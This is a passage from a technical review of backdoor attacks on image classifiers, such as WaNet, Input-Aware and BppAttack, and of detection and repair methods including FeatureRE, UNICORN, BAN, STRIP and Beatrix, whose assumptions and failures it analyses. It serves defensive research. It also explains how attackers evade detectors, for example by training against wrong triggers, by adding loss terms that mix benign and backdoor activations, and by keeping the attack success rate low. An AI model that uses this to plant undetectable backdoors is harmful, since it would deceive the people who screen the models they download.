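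BppAttack reports the same effect when its adversarial examples are dropped from training. In all three attacks, the trigger function alone was not enough to evade Neural Cleanse. The attacker also had to train the model on changes that resemble a trigger but must not activate the backdoor.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, reports that the output of backdoored models often changes slowly around triggered inputs. This makes the models vulnerable to searches that follow gradients, because a near miss still partly works and the search can improve it step by step. Training the model on wrong triggers presumably makes this harder, because near misses then give the correct class and the search gets little sign that it is close to the real trigger.

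### FeatureRE: looking for shared activations

Input-Aware triggers differ from image to image, but the classifier still gives them all the same label. Its internal activations must encode that the trigger matches the image, and this encoding could be the same every time. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), three of whom had also built BppAttack, based their FeatureRE method on this idea in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*.

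The network f can be split into f₁, the layers up to the last convolutional layer, and f₂, the rest, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). Suppose f₁ produced only four activations, and the last was close to 7 on every triggered image. A triggered truck might give (3, 1, 0, 7) and a triggered frog (0, 2, 4, 7). If a defender takes the activations of a clean ship, changes the last to 7 and passes them to f₂, the output should be "airplane". The defender doesn't need a trigger that matches the ship, because the change comes after the layers that check whether a trigger matches its image.

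FeatureRE searches for such activations and their values. For each class c, it minimises

L(f₂((1 − m)f₁(x) + mt), c)

over clean images x. The formula has the same shape as Neural Cleanse's, but here the mask m selects activations, and t holds the values that replace them.

Pixels have a fixed range of brightness, whereas activations have no natural limits. A search could therefore settle on values that no real picture would ever produce. To prevent this, FeatureRE simultaneously trains a network T that redraws images, and takes t from the average activations of the redrawn images T(x). Since T receives the image as input, it can make a different change to each one. Three limits apply:

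- The redrawn images must stay close to the originals.
- The selected activations must vary little from one redrawn image to the next.
- The mask may cover only about 5% of the activations.

The procedure adjusts T and m in turn. It flags the model if replacing the selected activations produces class c more than 80% of the time. It treats each pair of original and target classes separately, so it can also find all-to-all backdoors. In one test it found nine out of ten.

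This approach assumes that triggered images produce nearly the same values on a few neurons, and that those values determine the model's output regardless of the other neurons. To check this, Wang and colleagues examined models backdoored with six attacks, including Input-Aware and WaNet. They identified the neurons most responsible for the backdoor and found that most triggered images produced similar values on them.

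They then tested detection on CIFAR-10, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each attack. ABS, DeepInspect and K-Arm are earlier inversion methods that assume a fixed pattern. The table gives the percentage of networks each method classified correctly; random guessing would average 50%.

| Method | BadNets | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 95 | 78 | 58 |
| DeepInspect | 95 | 73 | 55 |
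| K-Arm | 100 | 73 | 55 |
| FeatureRE | 98 | 93 | 95 |

FeatureRE found 18 of the 20 WaNet models and 19 of the 20 Input-Aware models. The three older methods found between two and four of the Input-Aware models, which fits the argument that there is no shared pattern to recover, but they found 9 to 11 of the WaNet models. WaNet therefore evades fixed-pattern searches much less reliably than Input-Aware does. Many of the WaNet models evidently responded to some fixed pattern even though their attacker's trigger was a warp, perhaps because Wang and colleagues' models learned the warp less precisely than Nguyen and Tran's did.

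A further experiment supports the claim that FeatureRE locates the backdoor itself. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations it had selected, WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 dropped from 98.17% to 0.04%, and Input-Aware's from 92.44% to 0.38%, while clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 points. If the search had picked neurons that only happened to favour the target class, reversing their activations would probably not have removed the backdoor with so little effect on clean accuracy.

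The method needs about ten clean images per class and becomes much less accurate with fewer. It also wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models in both the WaNet and Input-Aware tests. That error rate matters to a customer who screens many downloaded models. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor and 5% of clean models were wrongly flagged, about five of every six flagged models would be clean. This figure is rough, because 20 models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

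### UNICORN: searching over transformations

WaNet's warp is impossible to write as a patch, but another description of the image might make it simple. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, therefore let the search choose the description. Their trigger has the form

B(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mt).

The function φ maps the image to another set of numbers, the mask and pattern modify those numbers, and φ⁻¹ maps the result back to pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula.

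BppAttack gives a simple example if we ignore its dithering. With 32 colour levels, a value of 100 splits into a level of 98.7 and a remainder of 1.3, and a value of 110 splits into 106.9 and 3.1. If φ splits every value this way, the trigger keeps the levels and sets all the remainders to zero. The pixel changes differ between images, but the mask and pattern under φ are the same for all of them. For WaNet, one could imagine a φ that separates a picture's content from its warping, with a trigger that changes only the warping.

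The defender doesn't know φ in advance, so UNICORN trains one neural network to approximate φ and another to approximate its inverse. For each class c, it optimises both networks, the mask and the pattern together to minimise the loss L(f(B(x)), c). Passing an image through both networks without a trigger must return nearly the same image. The mask must be small, and the triggered image must be similar to the original as measured by SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity.

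Such a flexible search can easily go wrong, because two neural networks that redraw an image could learn to fool the classifier without using any backdoor, as a generator of adversarial examples does. To guard against this, UNICORN includes a test on the activations at the last convolutional layer. It combines about 10% of the activations from an image with the recovered trigger with the rest from a different, clean image. If the trigger is a real backdoor, the classifier should still output class c. Like FeatureRE, the test assumes that the backdoor's activations determine the output whatever the others are.

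Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN on nine networks and eight attacks, including WaNet and BppAttack but not Input-Aware. The recovered triggers had an average ASR of 95.60%. The TrojAI report repeats this figure and calls UNICORN "a robust solution", but a high ASR shows only that the recovered trigger works on the model. It doesn't show that the trigger resembles the attacker's, or that the search would find no trigger in a clean model. Someone deciding whether to accept a model needs to know the second more than the first.

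Input-Aware would be a harder case than the eight attacks in the test. UNICORN uses the same mask and pattern for all images, so the trigger's effect on the pixels can vary only through φ. To express Input-Aware in this form, φ would have to capture how the attacker's generator matches patterns to images, so the defender's search would in effect have to reconstruct the generator.

### BTI-DBF and BAN: separating features and disturbing neurons

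FeatureRE and UNICORN both guess a target class and look for a trigger that leads to it. BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, starts by dividing the activations into benign ones, which the network uses to recognise objects, and backdoor ones. *BAN* (2024) gives its first step as minimising

L(f₂(f₁(x)m), y) − L(f₂(f₁(x)(1 − m)), y)

over the mask m, where y is the correct label of the clean image x. The first term is low if the activations that m keeps are enough to recognise the object. The second is subtracted, so the total also falls if the leftover activations give wrong answers. No target class appears in the formula, and the search does not have to try each class in turn.

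In its second step, BTI-DBF looks for a trigger that leaves the benign activations nearly unchanged and moves the backdoor activations as far as possible. The method relies on the two kinds of activations being separate and on clean images being enough to tell them apart.

The BAN paper argues that the first step can fail because nothing limits the size of the mask. The search can set all the mask's values to 1. The first term then receives every activation, so its loss is close to zero, and the second receives none. If f₂ then gives ten classes equal probability, its loss is 2.3 and the total is about −2.3. This looks like a good result, although the search hasn't separated anything.

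The BAN paper's claim that the mask will inevitably fill up with ones is a little too strong. If the leftover activations strongly favoured one wrong class, the second loss could be well above 2.3, and leaving those activations out of the mask would lower the total further. However, the search uses only clean images, on which a backdoor's neurons may be nearly inactive. Leaving them out would then lower the total by almost nothing, and the search could easily stop at the full mask. The BAN paper replaces this step with its own version, which restricts the mask, and reports that this fixes the problem.

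BTI-DBF can also struggle with a fixed trigger. *REFINE* (2025), which proposes a defence that avoids inversion, tests BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 against two attacks that use the same trigger for all images. BTI-DBF recovered the BadNets patch well. For Blended, which mixes one faint picture into every image, the recovered pattern differed significantly from the real one, and a repair based on it left the backdoor largely intact. Blended is difficult here because its trigger spreads over the whole image, as WaNet's does.

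BAN adds adversarial noise to the network's neurons instead of changing the image. This noise consists of small changes chosen to make the network perform worse, and it is meant to activate a backdoor without its trigger. Whether the attacker used a patch, a warp or a generator should matter less here, because the defender never has to describe the trigger. But noise can make a clean network fail too, so BAN works only if backdoored networks fail in a recognisably different way.

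### An outside test, and backdoors that seldom fire

In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models, using MNIST and CIFAR-100, and tested whether Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN identified them. UNICORN couldn't handle MNIST's greyscale images without modification, so they ran it only on CIFAR-100. Across different networks, the methods detected successful backdoors from BadNets and from AdvDoor, whose trigger is a single adversarial pattern for all images, but missed those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Detection was slightly better on ResNet18 than on the other networks.

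The test gives little information about WaNet because the WaNet backdoors were weak even without any defence. Their average ASR on CIFAR-100 was only 34% to 48%, depending on the network. A method that missed them might still find a properly trained WaNet backdoor. The test did not include Input-Aware. Abad and colleagues also describe testing only poisoned models, which measures missed backdoors but not false alarms. Four of BAN's five authors also worked on the review, so the test isn't wholly independent of BAN.

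Riaz and Yu (August 2026) reported in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that backdoors are harder to detect when they fire less often. They tested WaNet and LIRA with DeBackdoor, which searches for a trigger and scores how strongly the best one it finds pushes images towards a class. DeBackdoor flagged the high-ASR models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and passed all the low-ASR models as clean. LIRA models scored 0.92 to 1.00 at high ASR and 0.02 to 0.19 at low ASR, while clean models scored 0.10 to 0.32.

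The finding concerns how often the backdoor works, not whether its trigger depends on the image. Riaz and Yu saw the same effect with fixed patches. It also applies to Neural Cleanse, although they tabulate its results only for patches and blended patterns. A model that passes one of these searches may therefore still contain a weak backdoor.

### What the methods still assume

Each method drops the requirement that one small patch must work on every image, but puts another in its place.

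| Method | What the defender looks for | What must be true of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One mask and one pattern | A small patch works on every image |
| FeatureRE | A few activations and their values | Triggered images share these values, which decide the class by themselves |
| UNICORN | A transformation, with one mask and one pattern | After the transformation, one small trigger fits every image, and its activations decide the class by themselves |
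| BTI-DBF | A division of the activations into two groups | Benign and backdoor activations are separate, and clean images reveal the division |
| BAN | The effect of noise on the neurons | The noise affects backdoored networks differently from clean ones |
| DeBackdoor | A trigger with a high success score | The backdoor fires often |

An attacker who controls training can try to violate any of these conditions, as Nguyen and Tran did with the first. Wang and colleagues tested such an attack against FeatureRE by training a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that made the benign activations matter even when the trigger was present. FeatureRE's detection accuracy dropped from 98% on ordinary BadNets models to 65%. If it still recognized clean models as reliably as before, it detected only about a third of the backdoored ones.

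The evasion lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the ASR from 99.98% to 93.67%. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their assumption, since a network that mixes benign and backdoor activations does both jobs less well. A customer who knows what accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10 would probably notice a loss of seven points. But this was a single attempt by researchers who aimed to defend the method, and a dedicated attacker might evade it with smaller losses. Wang and colleagues didn't test the Wasserstein Backdoor, an obvious candidate because it already trains its generator to make triggered and clean activations alike.

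## Tests on images: human judges, heat maps and run-time filters

Once a model is in use, its owner can also check the images people send it. A person may notice that an image looks odd, or a program may detect an unusual response from the model. Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet to pass both checks. Input-Aware's patterns are plainly visible, so at best that attack can pass only the second.

### WaNet's user study

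To test whether people can see the warp, Nguyen and Tran picked 25 traffic signs at random from GTSRB. They made a triggered version of each sign with WaNet and with each of four earlier attacks. "Patched" attacks stamp a patch on the image, Blended mixes in a faint second picture, SIG adds wavy stripes and ReFool adds a fake reflection. Nguyen and Tran told the participants how each attack worked and what to look for. For each attack, 40 people then looked at the 25 originals mixed with the 25 triggered versions and judged whether each image was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

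| Attack | Triggered images | Clean images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Blended | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| SIG | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| ReFool | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| WaNet | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |

WaNet was by far the hardest to spot. Participants accepted 38.6% of its warped signs as genuine, which Nguyen and Tran say is "not far away" from the 50% expected from guessing. This comparison leaves out the clean images. Someone who called every picture genuine would be wrong about all the triggered ones, however obvious the trigger. Participants accepted 82.6% of the genuine signs, so they could often see a difference, and when they rejected an image, they were right 78% of the time. The warp is hard to see, but the study doesn't support the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title.

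Even so, inspection by eye would be a poor defence. If one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, viewers as good as these would reject about 174 clean images in every 1,000 checked and still miss the triggered one more than a third of the time. Ordinary viewers would probably do worse, since nobody would have briefed them or told them to expect tampering.

The two warped signs that participants caught most often were a circular sign that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved right edge. Real signs can look like this, but few in GTSRB do. Traffic signs may therefore be a hard test for WaNet, because people know what shape a sign should be, whereas warping would be harder to notice in a picture of a frog.

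Nguyen and Tran give no margins of error, and with only 25 images, the results depend a good deal on which signs were chosen. The 1,000 answers on warped signs were not independent, because 40 people judged the same 25 signs and some signs were easier than others. Independent answers would have a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. If error rates for individual signs had a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of signs alone would make the margin about 8 points. The gap between WaNet and the older attacks is much larger than that.

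### Later human studies

In the BppAttack paper, Wang and colleagues repeated the study with the same design and 40 people. For WaNet, viewers misjudged 42.0% of triggered images and 21.8% of clean ones, close to the original result. The paper gives an overall error rate of 30.9%, although the two figures average 31.9%. For BppAttack, the rates were 50.7% and 48.1%, so viewers did no better than guessing. Reducing the number of colours does not move outlines, so it removes the clue that gave away the warped signs.

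Two later studies made viewers choose between images, so a tendency to call everything genuine could not affect their scores. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 briefed people looked for the one triggered image in each group of five. They did about as well as random guessing, which would be wrong 80% of the time. In *Megatron* (2024), volunteers saw a clean image and its triggered version side by side and said which was malicious. For about half of the images, fewer than 48% of the answers were right.

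Both studies tested their own new attacks, not WaNet or Input-Aware. WaNet's changes would probably be easier to spot in the side-by-side test than in the original study, because a viewer who can see the unaltered sign doesn't have to remember how round it should be.

### Similarity scores

Human studies are slow, so most papers compare triggered images with their originals by formula. The simplest score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives as

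PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE).

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the average squared change per pixel. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If an attack brightens every pixel by 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels. If the attack instead changes one pixel in a hundred by 100, the MSE and PSNR are the same. Most people would miss the first change, but the second could be a visible bright patch in the corner.

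The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes SSIM as closer to human vision than PSNR, but Wang and colleagues argue that SSIM doesn't match human vision either. LPIPS, a third score, passes both images through a network trained for another purpose and adds up the weighted squared differences between their activations. A lower LPIPS score means the images are more alike.

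Scores that compare images pixel by pixel are poorly suited to warps. Moving a whole photograph one pixel to the left would change the value at almost every edge, yet nobody would notice. Abad and colleagues define a trigger as a small change to an image, but note that for WaNet, it isn't always possible to say by which distance measure the change is small.

For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues compared clean and triggered images from many attacks using SSIM and several other scores, some of them computed with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Most triggered images scored much like clean ones. The exception in the CLIP scores was Input-Aware on TinyImageNet, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a limit on how much the attack's generator may change an image. But Input-Aware's patterns are also easy to see on CIFAR-10, where the CLIP scores did not single them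 out, so a good score is weak evidence that people would miss a trigger.

A visible trigger matters only if a person looks at the image, and many classifiers process images that no person sees. In those cases, the attacker has to evade detection programs. Neither Input-Aware nor WaNet leaves a common patch for these programs to detect, because Input-Aware's trigger changes with the image and WaNet warps the image without adding anything to it.

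### Heat maps

Grad-CAM shows which parts of an image led a network to predict a class. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small maps, each recording where in the image the network detected a particular feature. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for the predicted class would respond to a change in each map, and uses the average response as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result into a heat map of the image.

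In a BadNets model, the patch is the feature that matters most for the target class, so the heat map lights up in one corner while the rest of the picture, including the truck, stays dark. Some defences make direct use of this. According to Wu and colleagues, Februus uses Grad-CAM to locate the trigger and then repaints that region with a generative network.

Nguyen and Tran applied Grad-CAM to triggered GTSRB images from BadNets and two later attacks, including Salem and colleagues' moving patch. The triggers stood out in the heat maps for all three. With Input-Aware, the heat spread over the image, because the network has to compare the trigger with the picture around it. WaNet's heat maps looked like those of a clean model, which is consistent with its trigger being a warp of the whole image.

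The evidence is a few example pictures for each attack. Nguyen and Tran don't measure how concentrated the heat is or report how many triggered images a program like Februus would catch. The maps are also coarse. In the usual version of the network they used for GTSRB, the last convolutional layer divides a 32 × 32 pixel image into only 4 × 4 cells, so a map taken from that layer couldn't outline a small pattern.

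### STRIP: blending the input with other images

STRIP tests each incoming image by mixing it with a series of clean images and recording the model's predictions. Mixing an ordinary image of a truck with images of a frog, a ship or a horse should produce varied and uncertain predictions. If the incoming image carries a BadNets patch, the patch remains in every mixture and the model keeps predicting "airplane".

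Entropy measures this variety. For one prediction it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives class i. If the model splits its probability evenly between four classes, H is 2. If it gives "airplane" 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among nine other classes, H is about 0.11. STRIP averages the entropy over all the mixtures and raises an alarm when the average is unusually low.

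The four-pixel strips show why this works for a fixed patch. The strip (0.2, 0.7, 1, 0) ends in the trigger. Mixing it equally with (0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.5) gives (0.55, 0.5, 0.8, 0.25), which still ends in a bright pixel followed by a dark one. A BadNets model would probably still respond to that ending. An Input-Aware model is trained to respond to the ending (1, 0) only after the beginning (0.2, 0.7), and the beginning is now (0.55, 0.5), so the trigger should fail.

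Mixing also spoils WaNet's trigger. The second picture adds unwarped edges, so only some of the edges in the mixture are displaced as the warping field requires. In Nguyen and Tran's tests, triggered images from both attacks had entropies in much the same range as clean images. They show this with histograms, but two groups can cover the same range and still differ in how often they fall at the low end. It would be clearer to report the share of triggered images that STRIP catches when it wrongly rejects, say, 1% of clean ones.

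Both attacks also passed STRIP in the all-to-all setting. As with Neural Cleanse, this is weaker evidence, because a BadNets patch might have passed there too.

### Smoothing and colour reduction

A simpler defence is to alter every image slightly before the model receives it, to try to destroy the trigger. Nguyen and Tran tested two ways of doing this on Input-Aware's CIFAR-10 models. Spatial smoothing evens out differences between neighbouring pixels, more strongly when its setting k is larger. Colour reduction stores each colour value in fewer bits. The table gives percentages, with a dash where Nguyen and Tran report no result.

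| Processing | All-to-one: clean accuracy | All-to-one: ASR | All-to-all: clean accuracy | All-to-all: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65 | 99.32 | 94.49 | 93.16 |
| Smoothing, k = 3 | 69.30 | 99.61 | 68.37 | 66.63 |
| Smoothing, k = 5 | 35.24 | 99.67 | 34.76 | 35.29 |
| Colour, 3 bits | 85.81 | 98.76 | 86.56 | 85.38 |
| Colour, 2 bits | – | – | 63.60 | 62.26 |
| Colour, 1 bit | 22.87 | 89.94 | 28.22 | 25.18 |

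Smoothing ruined the all-to-one model's accuracy on clean images but didn't reduce its ASR. Nguyen and Tran call this surprising and conclude that the backdoor is robust. Another possible explanation is that the model classifies any badly blurred image as an airplane, with or without a trigger.

The clean accuracy limits how many clean images the model could have labelled "airplane". At k = 5, it still classified 35.24% of clean images correctly, and real aeroplanes account for at most 10 points of that. At least 25% of clean images therefore correctly received another label, which leaves at most about 75% labelled "airplane". With triggers, 99.67% were labelled "airplane", so the trigger must still have been working. With colours reduced to one bit, the same calculation gives a limit of 87%, and the ASR was 89.94%, so the trigger may have contributed almost nothing.

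In the all-to-all model, the ASR fell together with clean accuracy. This fits the same account, although it looks like the opposite result. An all-to-all backdoor needs the model to recognise the true class, so if smoothing spoils recognition but leaves the trigger intact, the ASR should be close to clean accuracy. At k = 5, the ASR was 35.29% and clean accuracy was 34.76%. If smoothing had destroyed the trigger instead, the ASR would have been near 7%, the share of images that would be classified as the next class if the errors were spread evenly.

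Input-Aware's trigger still works after an image is smoothed, but not after STRIP mixes the image with another. One likely reason is that smoothing blurs the image and its trigger in the same way, so the two still match, whereas mixing adds a second image that the trigger was not made for.

In the all-to-one model, a triggered image keeps its label under heavy smoothing, while about two thirds of clean images lose theirs. Smoothing could therefore serve as a detector, much as mixing does in STRIP, although this test alone would wrongly flag about a third of clean images. TeCo, one of the run-time detectors in BackdoorBench, extends this idea by checking how consistently an image's label withstands different kinds of corruption. Smoothing does not distinguish clean from triggered images in the all-to-all model, because both lose their intended labels at about the same rate.

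### Photographs of a screen

Nguyen and Tran don't report a smoothing test for WaNet. In their closest experiment, they used a phone to photograph images on a screen, and the warp still triggered the backdoor 96% of the time. In the example they show, the model labelled a photographed car "automobile" and its warped version "airplane", both with more than 99.9% confidence.

A quarter-pixel shift could survive being photographed from a screen because a 32-pixel image has to be enlarged to fill even part of the screen, so each original pixel covers many pixels of the photograph. The camera's blur may be small compared with the warp, and shrinking the photograph for the classifier averages some of that blur away. Smoothing the 32-pixel image itself would be a harsher test.

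Photographing a screen with a phone tilts and stretches the picture a little, which could have set off the backdoor by accident. The model got only one of the 50 clean photographs wrong, so this happened at most once. The result supports Nguyen and Tran's decision to avoid warps that cameras produce.

### Removing the trigger from the image

Purifiers try to remove a trigger and recover the correct label, so the model can keep working during an attack. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents a purifier called TRIM, which needs only the model's predictions, whereas some other run-time detectors read the model's activations.

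TRIM uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions. It skips any region larger than a quarter of the image, since that is probably the main object or the background. It then erases each remaining region in turn, fills the gap to match the surroundings, and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all the marked regions of the original image at once and passes the result to the classifier. It also records the regions it has judged so that it can skip them if they reappear.

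Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM on an Input-Aware model for CIFAR-10, enlarging the images to 224 pixels so that they could be segmented. They compared it with ShrinkPad, which shrinks each image and pads the border, ZIP, which degrades the image and restores it with a generative model, and FLARE. FLARE is an odd choice for a run-time comparison, because its developers built it to clean training datasets. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that a defence wrongly treats as triggered. All figures are percentages.

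| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.56 | 98.12 | – |
| ShrinkPad | 69.90 | 47.30 | 11.50 |
| ZIP | 77.60 | 31.40 | 9.30 |
| FLARE | 83.50 | 21.60 | 6.90 |
| TRIM | 86.03 | 16.34 | 5.06 |

TRIM stopped most of the attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. About one in six triggered images still activated the backdoor, the highest ASR that TRIM left in any of the main CIFAR-10 tests. With a BadNets patch, the ASR was 3.30%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that triggers made for a single image seldom match the recorded regions and are harder to isolate.

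Still, TRIM could reduce Input-Aware's success far more than smoothing did because Input-Aware's mask confines the trigger to a small part of the picture. TRIM processes each image separately, so the trigger doesn't have to work on other images for TRIM to be effective. BackdoorBench lists Input-Aware's trigger as visible and local, and WaNet's as invisible and global. An attacker who expected TRIM could train with a mask that spreads the pattern over a larger area, though this would make the trigger even easier for people to see.

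Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test TRIM against WaNet, which should be a harder case. WaNet's warp runs through the whole picture, including the large regions that TRIM sets aside, so repainting one small region would leave the rest of the warp in place. TRIM did well against Blended, which normally covers the whole image too, but the main comparison apparently used triggers of only 3 × 3 pixels, so that result doesn't show how TRIM would handle WaNet.

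## Measurements inside the model: activations, neurons and repair

WaNet's warp changes each pixel only slightly, yet the network labels the clean picture "truck" and the warped one "airplane". Inside the network, a small difference in pixels must become a large difference in activations. A defender who has the model's files can look for that difference, or try to remove the parts of the network that produce it. Nguyen and Tran reported that their attacks, WaNet and Input-Aware, withstood the defenses of this kind that they tested. Later researchers detected Input-Aware's triggered images with a different statistic, and removed both backdoors with fairly ordinary repairs.

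### Latent separability

A network's output layer computes one score per class from the latent representation, which is the activations of the layer before it. Suppose there were only two activations, a and b, and the network answered "airplane" whenever a + b exceeded 6. Real airplanes might give values near (8, 0), because a responds to wings. Trucks with a trigger might give values near (1, 7), because b responds to the trigger. Both sums are 8, so both kinds of image get the label "airplane", but they form two separate clusters on a plot of a against b. Researchers call this separation latent separability.

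Ordinary training neither penalizes nor requires such a gap, because the loss depends only on the output. A network could give the triggered truck exactly the same activations as a real aeroplane, and the Wasserstein Backdoor includes a penalty meant to bring clean and triggered activations closer together.

The choice of layer matters too. A warped truck that the backdoored model classifies as an aeroplane still has almost the same pixels as a clean truck. Its activations must therefore differ from a real aeroplane's in the early layers, but the difference may have disappeared by the last layer.

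To look for two clusters, a defender needs some triggered images. Someone who trains on a poisoned dataset already has them, mixed in with the rest. A customer with a finished model has none until the attacker starts sending them, and so has to run these tests on incoming images.

### The tests in the original papers

Fine-Pruning needs only clean images. It assumes that some neurons are dedicated to the backdoor and respond weakly when no trigger is present. The defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons of one layer by how strongly they respond, and removes them one by one, starting with the least active. If the assumption holds, the ASR should drop sharply while clean accuracy is still high.

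Nguyen and Tran tested Fine-Pruning on Input-Aware and then on WaNet. Clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate on any dataset, however many neurons they removed. They concluded that Fine-Pruning could not mitigate either backdoor.

Mode connectivity starts with two compromised models and looks for a path between their weights. A number t gives the position on the path, with one model at t = 0, the other at t = 1, and a complete network at every value in between. The defender bends the path by training on a few clean images until the networks along it classify those images well. Both original models have a backdoor, but training on clean images does nothing to preserve one in the networks between them. The method's developers claim that a network at, for example, t = 0.1 can lose the backdoor and still be acceptably accurate.

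Nguyen and Tran applied mode connectivity to Input-Aware on CIFAR-10. Along the whole path, the error rate on triggered images (the share that missed the target class) stayed close to the error rate on clean ones. The largest gap, at t = 0.5 with 2,500 clean images, was 20 percentage points. With that gap, a network that classified 90% of clean images correctly would still classify about 70% of triggered images as the target class.

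Spectral signatures is a method for cleaning training data, but Nguyen and Tran also tested WaNet against it. The method collects the latent representations of many images, finds the direction v in which they vary most, and measures each image's position along v. If triggered images form a cluster far from the clean ones, the gap between the two should account for most of the variation, so v should point across the gap and the triggered images should lie at one end.

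Nguyen and Tran compared 5,000 clean and 1,172 WaNet images from CIFAR-10, and the histograms of the two groups overlapped completely. They suggest that a few backdoor neurons dominate the representation in older attacks, and that WaNet has no such neurons. They cite the failure of Fine-Pruning as evidence.

Neither conclusion follows from these tests. In the spectral signatures test, 1,172 of the 6,172 images, or 19%, are triggered. Suppose the centres of the triggered and clean groups lie 4 units apart in some direction, and each group has a variance of 1 along it. The overall variance in that direction is then 1 + 0.19 × 0.81 × 16, or about 3.5. If the images also vary in another direction with a variance of 9, perhaps because some show the object from the side and others from the front, then v points in that second direction. The two groups' histograms along v would coincide, even though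 a cut halfway between their centres along the first direction would misplace only about 2% of each group. The WaNet result therefore rules out only a gap large enough to dominate the variance.

### Beatrix: how channels respond together

The detection method Beatrix looks at pairs of channels. A convolutional layer has n channels, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at each of m positions in the image. Writing the activations as a table v with n rows and m columns, Beatrix computes the Gram matrix

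G = vvᵀ,

whose entry for channels i and j is the sum, over all positions, of one channel's activation times the other's. The entry is large when the two features appear strongly in the same places.

With two channels and two positions, a real aeroplane might give (3, 1) in both channels, while a triggered truck that the network labels "airplane" might give (3, 1) in one and (1, 3) in the other. Each channel averages 2 on both images, so a method that compares averages finds no difference. The entry for the pair of channels is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 for the aeroplane and 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 for the truck.

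Beatrix also raises the activations to a power p before multiplying them and takes the p-th root afterwards, which gives strong activations more weight. With p = 2, the entries become 9.1 and 4.2, so the larger is now more than twice the smaller. In the paper's tests, powers up to 4 were enough.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* also gives a general reason why this works better than comparing averages. If a group of representations x has mean u and covariance S, then the average of xxᵀ is

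E[xxᵀ] = uuᵀ + S.

Two groups with the same mean still differ in this quantity if their covariances differ. Older methods rely on the means. Activation Clustering splits each class's images into two clusters and checks how well the split fits. SCAn models the two groups as bell curves with different centres and the same covariance. The Beatrix paper reports that about 60% of the features tested in an Input-Aware model did not follow a bell curve.

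Beatrix compares an incoming image's matrix with those of clean images from the class that the network predicts. For each entry, it computes the median and the median absolute deviation over the clean images, and allows a range of ten deviations on either side of the median. It then averages how far the incoming image's entries fall outside their ranges. The defender sets the alarm threshold using clean images, for instance so that 95% of them pass.

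Beatrix's designers retrained Input-Aware with Nguyen and Tran's code and compared Beatrix with other methods on two tasks. In the first, the defender has a mixed collection of images and must identify the target class. In the second, images arrive one at a time and the defender must pick out the triggered ones. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine recall (the share of true cases found) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

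| Task and method | Fixed triggers, GTSRB | Fixed triggers, CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware, GTSRB | Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target class: Activation Clustering | 92.5 | 79.1 | 11.1 | 42.1 |
| Target class: SCAn | 96.2 | 91.4 | 36.9 | 47.1 |
| Target class: Beatrix | 96.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Single images: STRIP | 91.9 | 91.7 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
| Single images: SCAn | 91.4 | 93.5 | 75.3 | 33.0 |
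| Single images: Beatrix | 98.1 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 97.2 |

Input-Aware defeats the methods that compare averages. Half of the individual images carried triggers, so a defender who flagged every image would score 67, more than twice STRIP's score. Beatrix performed almost as well against Input-Aware as against fixed triggers.

An even mixture of clean and triggered images gives any detector higher precision than it would have if triggered images were rarer. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix's recall of 99.0% and precision of 95.4% mean that it wrongly flagged about 95 of the 2,000 clean images. If only one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, Beatrix would raise about 48 false alarms for every real one on CIFAR-10 and about two on GTSRB. Some false alarms are probably clean images that the network misclassifies, since a clean truck that it mistakes for an aeroplane also has activations unlike those of real aeroplanes.

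Beatrix needs few trusted images. Its experiments used 30 per class, but eight were enough to identify the target class, and the method still worked when up to five of the 30 secretly carried triggers. All-to-all backdoors are harder to detect because every class receives triggered images, so none stands out. Beatrix's raw scores were mostly higher for these classes than for the untouched classes of other models, but a defender would need a model with untouched classes for comparison.

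### Why the tests disagree

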